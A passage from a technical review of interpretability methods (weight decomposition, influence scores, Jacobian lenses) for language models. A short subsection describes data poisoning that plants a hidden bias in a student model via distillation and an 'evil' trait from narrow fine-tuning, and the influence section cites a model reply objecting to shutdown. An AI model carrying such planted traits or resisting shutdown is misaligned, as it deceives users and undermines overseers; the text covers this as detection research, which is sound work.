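On the pentagon network, L3D found all five features, with directions almost parallel to the true ones and a reconstruction error of 19%. A harder test used a network that computes weighted sums of 10 inputs with only 5 hidden units, so the same weights serve several inputs. L3D assigned one subnetwork to each input with an error of 6.4%, and the weights read off the subnetworks closely matched the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$). In a deeper network that squares its inputs, changing the parameters along one direction mainly affected the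 corresponding output, although the error was 32%. Part of that error arose because the settings allowed only half a direction per input on average.

Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model into 100 subnetworks. Many had a recognizable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". But the reconstruction error was 40%, and nobody knows the true subnetworks of that model. L3D relies on gradients at the trained parameters, which describe only small changes, so it could miss a mechanism that responds very differently to large changes than to small ones.

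### Components learned by removing parts of the network

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replace the local gradient with a test of what happens when parts of the network are missing. Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top ,$$

plus a small remainder. They compare this with an SVD that may have more components than the matrix has rows or columns, and that groups weights by their effect on the final output.

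A second network learns to predict which components matter for each token. Training then fully or partly removes random combinations of the components predicted not to matter, and penalizes any change in the output. It also searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. Removing all the unimportant components at once would be too weak a test, because two components that push the output in opposite directions can cancel out, so removing both has no effect even if removing either one alone would. Further penalties favour components that matter for few tokens.

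Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many have a clear role. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Most components in the attention layers spread over several attention heads, which researchers usually study one at a time.

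A known weakness of sparse dictionaries for activations is that larger ones tend to split broad features into ever narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD eight times as many components, however, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. VPD also made little use of the extra room for superposition. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, but the average number of components in use per matrix was only about 415. Some matrices may use more than 768, but for the model as a whole, being able to use directions that aren't perpendicular probably mattered more than being able to use more directions.

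The components do not yet account for everything the model does. The loss was 2.72 with all of them, against 2.71 for the original model. With only the important ones, it rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the output distribution moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but a 160-step search destroyed it (25.3). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches would not be desirable.

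VPD is also much harder to scale than an eigenvector calculation. It trains a set of components and a second network against five competing loss terms, and the model it was used on was about a hundredth the size of the one Merullo and colleagues analysed with two small matrices per layer weight.

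## Influence studies of large language models

Influence scores let researchers start with text a language model wrote and look for the training documents that made it more likely. The AI company Anthropic calls this top-down interpretability. Decomposing weights works in the opposite direction, from the inside of the network towards its behaviour, and Anthropic thinks the two approaches should eventually meet.

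### The first study at scale

In a 2023 study from Anthropic, Grosse and colleagues first checked EK-FAC scores on much smaller networks, where they could minimize the proximal Bregman objective directly and compare the results with the scores. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster. This supports EK-FAC as an estimate of the Bregman response, but only in small networks.

They then computed scores for models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Each candidate document required its own gradient, so searching all the pretraining data would have taken about as much computation as pretraining. They narrowed the search with TF-IDF, a standard formula that favours documents sharing rare words with the query, but this filter discards documents that express the same idea in different words. To find some of those, they also searched an unfiltered sample, compressing the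 query gradients so that they could compare the sample with many queries in one pass.

In larger models, the most influential training passages were related to the query more abstractly. One query, for example, was a reply in which a model objects to being shut down. The most influential passages for the smallest model shared strings such as "continue existing" with the reply but were otherwise irrelevant, while those for the largest model dealt with themes such as survival and humanlike emotions in AI. Influence between languages was also stronger in larger models.

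Word order limited this abstraction. If a prompt describes the first US president and the model answers "George Washington", a document that gives the description before the name can have a strong influence. The influence fell almost to zero when the name came first. Next-word prediction trains a model to produce the name from the description only when the description comes first.

The finding on word order is based on controlled changes to the text, but the finding on abstraction relies largely on people reading the top-ranked passages. Readers can usually find some connection between a passage and an output, so later researchers looked for stricter tests.

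### TrackStar's search of a whole corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched an entire pretraining corpus without filtering it first. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million English web passages, about 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, converts each gradient $g$ into a shorter vector

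$$u = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{g}{\sqrt V}$$

and scores a passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's. The conversion works as follows:

1. Divide each entry of $g$ by the square root of its average squared size, $V$. The optimizer already keeps estimates of $V$ for training. This step prevents a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the score.
2. Apply a Kronecker-structured random projection $P$, like LoGra's, that leaves 65,536 numbers.
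3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ contains the average products of the projected gradients' entries. This is half-whitening, as in EOGP, with $R$ as the curvature matrix.

Passages that resembled only the format of the question often ranked too high. Chang and colleagues therefore computed $R$ as a weighted average of a matrix from the training passages and one from the queries, with a weight of 0.9 or 0.99 on the query matrix. Suppose every query has a component of 10 for the shared wording and 1 for the particular fact, while training passages have an average squared size of 1 in both. A passage that matches only the wording has a cosine of 0.995 with the query, and one that matches only the fact has a cosine of 0.10. With a weight of 0.9 on the query matrix, the cosines become 0.73 and 0.69.

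Using the cosine also stops passages with large gradients from ranking highly for every query. At two bytes per number, the vectors for the whole corpus would take about 48 TB.

Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the search. In one test, Chang and colleagues looked for sentences that state a given fact and measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of one over the rank of the first correct result. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had 300 distracting sentences, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million. They attribute most of the failure to TRAK's choice of output function and its lack of length normalization. A test with a small pool of candidates, such as the 1,000 examples used for EOGP, can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in a much larger search.

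### Stating a fact and influencing it

Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts as queries, written as prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They checked whether the retrieved passages stated the fact, using a language model as the judge for the web corpus. They measured influence with the tail-patch score, which in this study is the rise in the correct answer's probability after one extra training step.

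The two measures favoured different methods. BM25, a classical search formula based on shared words, was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more. Some of TrackStar's passages did not state the fact but gave the model more exposure to parts of it, for example by repeating a name or showing which answers are common for that kind of question. The gap between the two measures narrowed as models grew and trained on more text.

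The tail-patch test suits gradient methods because a gradient inner product predicts, to first order, the effect of one small training step. Even so, the results show that a passage can state a fact clearly but do little to strengthen the model's answer.

### Tracing social reasoning in OLMo3-7B

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a corpus support a whole skill. They applied TrackStar to OLMo3-7B, an open model with public training data, and used four multiple-choice benchmarks as queries. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. Of the other two, one tests knowledge of the social sciences and the other tests knowledge of science and mathematics (STEM).

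Matlin and colleagues considered scores for single documents too noisy to interpret. The scores depend on the choice of approximation and ignore interactions between documents, and compressing each weight matrix's gradient to 256 numbers adds more error. The researchers therefore sorted documents into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged the scores of up to 10,000 documents in each, for a total sample of 5.7 million.

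Averaging 10,000 scores cuts independent errors by a factor of 100, but it doesn't remove errors that the scores share. These include the random projection's error on what the documents in a category have in common, since every document goes through the same projection. They also include structural errors in the curvature. Every score also relies on another approximation, which takes the document gradients from the base model and the query gradients from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions.

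The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), gives correlations across the 576 categories of only 0.06 to 0.22 between SocialIQA and the other three benchmarks. Those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Literature, social life and customer support had a positive influence on SocialIQA, while the other benchmarks relied more on technical documentation.

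The most influential category for SocialIQA was customer support text about literature, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average category. It contains about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion documents that Matlin and colleagues classified, or 0.003%. A high average score means that a typical document in the category has a strong influence, but the category's total contribution may still be small. Matlin and colleagues sampled the categories equally to measure the small ones, and their results do not rank categories by total contribution.

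To test the scores, they made the base model unlearn selected documents by training it further to raise the loss on those documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they compared the documents with the highest influence on a benchmark with randomly chosen ones. The influential group had 200 documents and the random group had 1,000, according to the team's data explorer, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026). The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the influential group than after unlearning the random group.

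| Benchmark | Median extra loss, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| STEM knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The SocialIQA result is clear, but it is weaker evidence than retraining would be. Unlearning moves the parameters along the gradients of the chosen documents, which the scores select for their alignment with the benchmark's gradients. Such a step is likely to damage benchmark performance even if the model learned the skill elsewhere, so the lack of a clear effect on the other three benchmarks is a poor result for the scores. The comparison also tests the ranking of documents within a topic more than it tests the study's main claim, which is about differences between categories. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social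 reasoning*, an account by Ai2, the institute that built OLMo3, warns against reading the results as a recipe, such as adding more literature.

### Removing a property and looking for its source

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed a test in which they knew which sentences contained the property of interest. For a grammatical pattern or a fact, they proceeded as follows:

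1. Find all the training sentences that contain the property.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Check how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question contain the property.

Each question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Training sentences were ranked by the difference between their influence on the correct version and on the incorrect one, which cancels the influence on the words the two versions share. The GPT-2-type models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

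They compared TrackStar, K-FAC on compressed gradients, and a gradient similarity score that does not use curvature. The table gives the best of the three results for the largest training sets.

| Property | Example | Top ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Order of words in "which" questions | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
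| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | Warsaw is Poland's capital | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is Poland's capital | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while ignoring curvature gave the worst results throughout. Precision on reflexive pronouns was much higher in models trained on less text, but the amount of training text made only a modest difference for the other patterns. BM25 always found sentences with reflexive pronouns because it could match the pronoun. It equalled the best influence method on "which" questions and did worse on everything else.

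Even isolating facts was difficult. Removing every sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact, and often sentences that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points. On Wikipedia, only 261 facts passed step 3. Among the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest for each of these facts, 66% mentioned just one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both.

Some of the results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to length normalization, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Length normalization keeps long, atypical documents out of TrackStar's results, but it can also bias the results toward very short texts.

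These experiments used one random seed and default settings for most methods. Ranking by difference also requires a user to know the correct answer and a suitable wrong one. Without the wrong answer, the rankings stayed similar for facts, "there" sentences and "which" questions, but were inadequate for reflexives and for words that need a negation.

### Are the other influential sentences mistakes?

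A sentence without the target property could still have helped the model learn that property. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the apparent errors for grammatical patterns were related to the target pattern in a similar way. Only retraining can show whether the model learned the pattern from these sentences.

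Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, retrained models for this purpose. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For a correct sentence $x^+$ and an incorrect one $x^-$, they measured influence on

$$f = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}} .$$

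Accuracy would not work because it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The gradient of $f$ weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 if the model has no preference and about 0.02 if $m = 4$, so the scores mainly reflect preferences that are still weak.

They ranked the sentences with EK-FAC and used handwritten grammatical rules to exclude direct examples of the phenomenon. Then they removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained with the same initial parameters and data order. As a control, they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

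Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 phenomena and all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those selected for another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3 points.

Sentences chosen by BM25 had less effect, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result. But the influential sentences shared grammatical structure with the phenomenon. They partly met the conditions in its rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random group.

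In the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them also did less damage than removing indirect ones. Dai and colleagues picked the direct examples at random and the indirect ones by influence, so this result does not show that indirect evidence matters more.

The damage tended to be greatest where the original model was weakest, so some of the removed sentences may have supported fragile patterns instead of a general rule. The handwritten rules may also have missed some direct examples. Still, the experiment provides the strongest evidence in this section that influence scores can find useful pretraining text that a keyword search would miss. This evidence is limited to large groups of sentences and a small model, and it does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

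### Poisoned data with a known source

Safety researchers want to trace a model's unwanted traits to the training data behind them, but the text of that data may show no obvious sign of the trait. *IF-Guide* (2025) found standard influence functions ineffective at identifying the training records behind toxic output and developed a version that scores individual tokens. *Concept Influence* (2026) measured influence on a concept instead, and tested this on an "evil" trait that a 7-billion-parameter model acquired from narrow fine-tuning on data such as insecure code and bad medical advice.

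Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's answers, can produce the same problem. The student may inherit the teacher's unwanted traits even after developers filter out every answer that openly displays them. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) studied this with Phantom Transfer, a dataset of poisoned and clean versions of the teacher's answers. Because researchers know where the trait comes from, they can check whether a method finds it. One of the paper's methods, GradDiff, identified the trait without a prior description of it.

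Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) gives figures for removing the poison, but it is a machine-written satirical summary, so they need checking against the original. By its account, the teacher secretly favoured a subject such as Ronald Reagan, and the student mentioned the subject in 63% of tests. Replacing 1% of the poisoned answers with clean ones reduced this to 37% when MAGIC chose the answers, 54% when a language model chose them by reading, and 61% when the choice was random. A version of MAGIC designed for such replacements reduced it to 31%.

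If these figures are right, gradients revealed a signal that a reader mostly missed. But MAGIC differentiates through the whole training run, so its success does not carry over to the scores used for pretraining data. Barlark also reports that the methods required a lot of computation and that Rosser and colleagues consider the task unrealistically favourable. Developers tracing an unknown trait would rarely have a clean version of each suspect document.

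## Jacobians used to read the internal states of language models

Influence scores connect a model's output to its training data, while the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last layer helps show what the model is computing as it produces that output. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used such Jacobians to read and edit the internal states of Claude models. This is the clearest use so far of whole-network gradients on commercial language models.

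### The Jacobian lens

At every token position, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer reads it and adds to it. The output layer's weight matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding, turns the final vector into token scores. An older technique, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the vector at a middle layer. It works only if the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one.

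Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the change of coordinates with an averaged Jacobian. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{L,t'}$ the residual stream at the last layer and the same or a later position $t'$. Their Jacobian lens is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \operatorname{lens}(h) = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h)\bigr).$$

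The average is over positions and a thousand text passages, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation $h$ tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, and the unembedding maps the first to "web" and the second to "spider". A middle layer represents a spider along the first coordinate, and later layers move this representation to the second. For $h = (1, 0)$, the logit lens gives "web". The Jacobian of the later layers has rows $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, so it maps $h$ to $(0, 1)$, and the Jacobian lens gives "spider".

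Another alternative, the tuned lens, learns a linear map that predicts the model's output from the middle layer. It uses any correlation that improves this prediction, so it tends to show the final answer before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on prompts with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered the step most often and the tuned lens least often.

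### Causal tests on Claude models

Each token has its own lens vector, a row of $W_U J_\ell$, and researchers can edit an activation along these vectors. To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues put their lens vectors in the columns of a matrix $V$, compute the coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$, and replace $h$ with

$$h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same.

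One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" and "ant" in the model's internal state changes its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

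The lens vector for "ant" might overlap with the one for "6". To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect at layers about 17% earlier than exchanging the answers did, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

They then built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts about each concept. They split each vector into a part that a few lens vectors can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the naming test and 10–15% in the two-step test, but it produced most of the effect.

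| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: new item among top five outputs | Two-step question: answer changes as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part expressed by lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so a large effect is partly a result of that selection. The two-step results are stronger evidence, because the selection does not guarantee that "ant" will lead to 6 rather than to the word "ant".

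The effect also depended on the task. When the model was given a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" and "French" in its internal states made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so some processing bypasses the states that the lens reads. The lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It is therefore better for suggesting which concepts a model may be using than for ruling any out.

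Two attempts on small models gave less favourable results. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the Jacobian lens recovered the model's next token less often than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis, found the same weakness on the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium and reduced it by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J$. These results are consistent with the Claude study, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token. They leave open whether the lens can find intermediate steps in models this small.

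### How Anthropic computed the average

According to the pseudocode in their appendix, Gurnee and colleagues computed exact rows of the Jacobian instead of estimating it with random probes. For every passage, they ran one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream. Pass $i$ starts with a 1 in coordinate $i$ at every position of the target layer and 0 elsewhere, and it returns row $i$ of the Jacobian for all earlier layers at once. They sampled only the text, a thousand passages of 128 tokens. Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, credits them with a random-probe estimator, but the published pseudocode doesn't use one.

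The pseudocode sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. For passages of equal length, this changes $J$ only by a constant factor, which the rescaling step removes. For Sonnet 4.5, the target was the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings.

Ten passages were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two, and more passages helped only modestly. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that on GPT-2 Medium the error falls as one over the square root of the number of passages and is about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20.

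Exact Jacobian rows can be computed even for very large models. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* describes a lens for a model with about 950 billion parameters and a residual stream of 6,144 dimensions. Computing 64 rows at a time required 96 batched backward passes for each of the 250 passages. Lenses computed from the two halves of the data had a median similarity of 0.997, which indicates little sampling error. Both halves came from Wikipedia, so the comparison does not test whether other kinds of text would give the same lens.

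### What random probes could save

Let $K$ be the $d \times d$ Jacobian for one passage, averaged over positions, so that $J$ is the average of $K$ over passages. Draw a probe $z$ with random $\pm 1$ entries. One backward pass gives $K^\top z$, and

$$z\,(K^\top z)^\top = z z^\top K, \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[z z^\top\bigr] = I .$$

A single pass thus gives an unbiased estimate of the whole matrix, whereas the exact method takes $d$ passes. But the estimate is very noisy, with an expected squared error, summed over all entries, of $(d-1)\lVert K \rVert_F^2$.

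A fair comparison gives both methods the same total number of backward passes, $B$. The exact method can then use $B/d$ passages, while probing can use $B$ passages with one probe each. Let $V$ be the average of $\lVert K - J \rVert_F^2$, which measures how much the Jacobian varies between passages. The expected squared errors in $J$ are

$$\text{exact rows: } \frac{dV}{B}, \qquad\quad \text{random probes: } \frac{dV + (d-1)\lVert J \rVert_F^2}{B} .$$

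Random probes are never the better choice. They cover $d$ times as many passages, but their noise cancels that advantage and adds a second term to the error. They also need a forward pass for every extra passage.

Open-source projects have used random projections anyway. *jspace-lenses* provides a lens for Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, fitted with 32 random projections and 1,000 passages. If each passage had its own projections, the second term alone would give an error of 36% of the size of $J$. Computing every row exactly on eight passages would take about as many backward passes and avoid that term.

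Mosafer used eight Gaussian probes on each of 100 passages. For the smallest model, which has 576 dimensions, the same calculation gives an error of at least 85%. Mosafer also tested whether the lens could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The lens scored 0.58 on the instruction-tuned version of the smallest model, where chance is 0.5, with a spread of 0.11 across five fits with different random seeds. The large error from probe noise could explain much of that spread.

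Random probes save computation when researchers don't need the whole matrix. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* applies the same 32 random probes to 24 checkpoints of one model to see how the Jacobian changes during training. This takes 32 backward passes per passage of text instead of the 4,096 needed for the full matrix, and reusing the probes avoids adding random differences between checkpoints. The comparison works only after subtracting each probe from its product with the Jacobian, which removes the part of the residual stream that passes through unchanged. An untrained model had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with the trained one before the subtraction and 0.008 after it.

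A few products $K^\top z$ with random $z$ can also estimate summaries of $K$, such as the total sensitivity $\lVert K \rVert_F^2$, just as they estimate a kernel's trace. *Q-WAM* (2026), which is about compressing models that predict actions, uses such products to estimate averages of $K^\top K$. A researcher who wants to monitor only a hundred words doesn't need random vectors. Starting the backward pass from a word's unembedding vector $w$ gives $K^\top w$, so a hundred such passes give all hundred lens vectors for a passage exactly.

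A low-rank estimate could reduce the computation further. Randomized SVD with a target rank of 50 and 10 extra vectors takes 120 products per passage, provided that every passage uses the same test vectors so the products can be averaged. The estimate is good enough if the singular values of $J$ fall quickly, or if only its strongest directions matter.

The evidence on how fast the spectrum decays is mixed. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that capturing 90% of the spectral variance on GPT-2 Medium takes 562 to 858 of the 1,024 dimensions, depending on the layer. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) describe a rapid decay on Gemma-2-2B but still keep 1,536 of 2,304 directions. Elie's *J-space, open models*, a set of experiments largely run and written up by an AI agent, reports 200 to 600 effective directions among the lens vectors of 4,096 common tokens. This count uses the effective-rank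 formula from the kernel measurements, which gives little weight to a long tail of weak directions.

Part of the difficulty is that the residual stream's unchanged part adds a full-rank identity matrix to $J$. Subtracting the identity first would be a fairer test, because $J - I$ could be close to low rank even if $J$ is not.

### What the average keeps

An average of Jacobians may not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged. Suppose the Jacobian is diag(3, 1) in half of all contexts and diag(1, 3) in the other half. In every context, the Jacobian amplifies one coordinate direction three times as much as the other, but the average, diag(2, 2), amplifies all directions equally.

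In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this and illustrate it on four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They computed 768 exact Jacobians for each model and plotted their singular values and vectors in two dimensions. In these plots, the average Jacobian did not behave like the individual ones.

To explain what the average does preserve, they write $K(c,\tau)$ for the Jacobian in context $c$ from one position to the position $\tau$ tokens later. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the size of the averaged response is then a product of three factors:

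$$\lVert Jv \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v) .$$

- $a(v)$ is the average length of the response $K(c,\tau)\,v$.
- $\rho_\tau(v)$, lag coherence, is the share of that length that remains after averaging over $\tau$. It is 1 if the response is the same at every later token.
- $\rho_c(v)$, context coherence, is the share that then remains after averaging over contexts.

Suppose one feature always produces a response of 1, while another produces 3 in half of all contexts and −3 in the rest. The second response is three times as large but has a context coherence of zero, so it cancels out in the average. The lens therefore favours directions with a strong and consistent effect. It may miss a concept whose effect depends on an instruction earlier in the prompt, such as "today is opposite day".

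None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along $v$. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that lens vectors never account for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether these directions form a "global workspace", a term Gurnee and colleagues borrow from a theory of consciousness.

On held-out text, the leading lens directions were more coherent than random ones in all four open models, and coherence fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. Principal components of the activations were less neatly ordered but often had large effects too. In Qwen3-14B, their effects matched those of the lens directions in magnitude from the sixth component onward. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers to track hidden variables with known properties. The lens generally ranked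 these variables as the theory predicts, though the ranking was noisier when the variables differed in context coherence. The tests on language models used only one layer of each model. The theory concerns singular vectors of $J$, which the lens combines to form its token vectors.

Exact local Jacobians are not clearly better than the averaged Jacobian. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) compares the two on Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA models. It attributes the weaknesses of the local Jacobians to noise, because each one also reflects its particular context.

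### A separate Jacobian for each input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, uses the dependence on context to explain one prediction at a time. In many open models, the nonlinear steps multiply a signal by a factor that itself depends on the input, such as an attention weight. Golden computes these factors for one prompt and treats them as constants during differentiation. The result, called the detached Jacobian, has one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input embedding $x_i$, and together they reproduce the model's output vector:

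$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i .$$

The relative error was about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. Golden applied the method to six model families, and the largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The matrices had very few large singular values. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of the leading singular vectors translated into possible next words such as "most", or into words related to the Golden Gate Bridge.

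A few random test vectors could find such directions, which would help because every new prompt needs its own matrices. But the average Jacobian may not have low rank even if the Jacobian for each prompt does. For example, if the Jacobian is diag(1, 0) for half of all prompts and diag(0, 1) for the rest, each has rank one but their average has rank two.

The detached Jacobian reproduces the output exactly, but this is weak evidence that its singular vectors explain the output. For a single input vector $x$, the matrix $y x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ also maps $x$ to $y$, and it contains no information about the network. The argument for the detached Jacobian is that it is derived from the model's own operations, but it leaves out how the attention weights and other factors got their values.

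The detached derivative also predicts changes in the output poorly. For $f(x) = x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$, freezing the first factor gives a detached derivative of 3. Multiplying it by $x$ gives the correct output, 9, whereas the ordinary derivative, 6, gives 18. But if $x$ rises to 4, the true output is 16, and the ordinary derivative predicts $9 + 6 = 15$, while the detached one predicts $9 + 3 = 12$.

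### Second derivatives and large changes

Token attribution estimates how much each word of a prompt contributed to an output. First derivatives can miss a word's contribution entirely. Suppose a prompt contains two words, $a$ and $b$, either of which is enough to produce the answer. If each variable is 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is absent, the output is $f = a + b - ab$. When both words are present, both first derivatives are zero, so gradient-based attribution gives both words a score of zero.

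Hessian-based token attribution adds the next term of the expansion:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f^\top \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta .$$

$H$ is now the Hessian with respect to the input embeddings, not the parameters. In the example, its rows are $(0, -1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Removing both words gives $\delta = (-1, -1)$ and a predicted change of −1, which equals the true change. The off-diagonal entries measure how words interact. A detached Jacobian omits these interactions when one word acts only through a factor that the method freezes.

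For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the Hessian $H$ has $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ entries. One Hessian-vector product with a token's embedding gives that token's interactions with all the others, so 1,000 products cover every pair. Fast attention routines often do not support second derivatives, so *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), which computes Jacobian-vector products by differentiating twice, uses a slower form of attention.

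Second derivatives still describe the output only near one point. If the output is $a + b$ but cannot exceed 1, it is flat around the point where both words are present. Every derivative there is zero, although removing both words changes the output from 1 to 0. We can detect this effect only by removing the words or by following the output along the path between the two prompts.

The Jacobian lens has the same limitation. $J$ describes the effect of a small change to an activation, but the lens multiplies $J$ by the entire activation. The exchanges on Claude avoid this problem because the real network runs after each edit. The size of the edit also matters. In a test that exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 trials gave the intended answer, and 101 did when the edit was twice as strong.

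Mosafer measured how strongly the averaged Jacobian carries a safety-related direction towards the output, compared with random directions. Mosafer then ran steering experiments, pushing activations along a direction and observing the model's behaviour, and concluded that the measure is descriptive, not causal.

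## Cost and error at a trillion parameters

Chang and colleagues searched a complete pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so this section considers a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The first case is a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter.

### A dense model

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about four. Training $N$ parameters on $T$ tokens therefore takes roughly

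$$6NT = 6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention.

A Hessian spectrum is cheap by this standard. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, the study that measured the 120-billion-parameter model, compute each HVP from two gradients, which makes $12N$ operations per token. With $s$ probes, $m$ Lanczos steps and $n$ tokens of text, the cost as a share of training is

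$$\frac{12N\,s\,m\,n}{6NT} = \frac{2\,s\,m\,n}{T} .$$

Estimating a spectrum with ten probes, 100 Lanczos steps per probe and a million tokens takes $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about one part in 7,500 of the training run. Both operation counts are proportional to the model's size, so this fraction does not rise for a larger model. One probe would probably be enough to estimate the density alone, and would take a tenth of the operations. The rest of each Lanczos step is negligible, adding less than 2% to the time of the HVP in Granziol and Juarev's tests.

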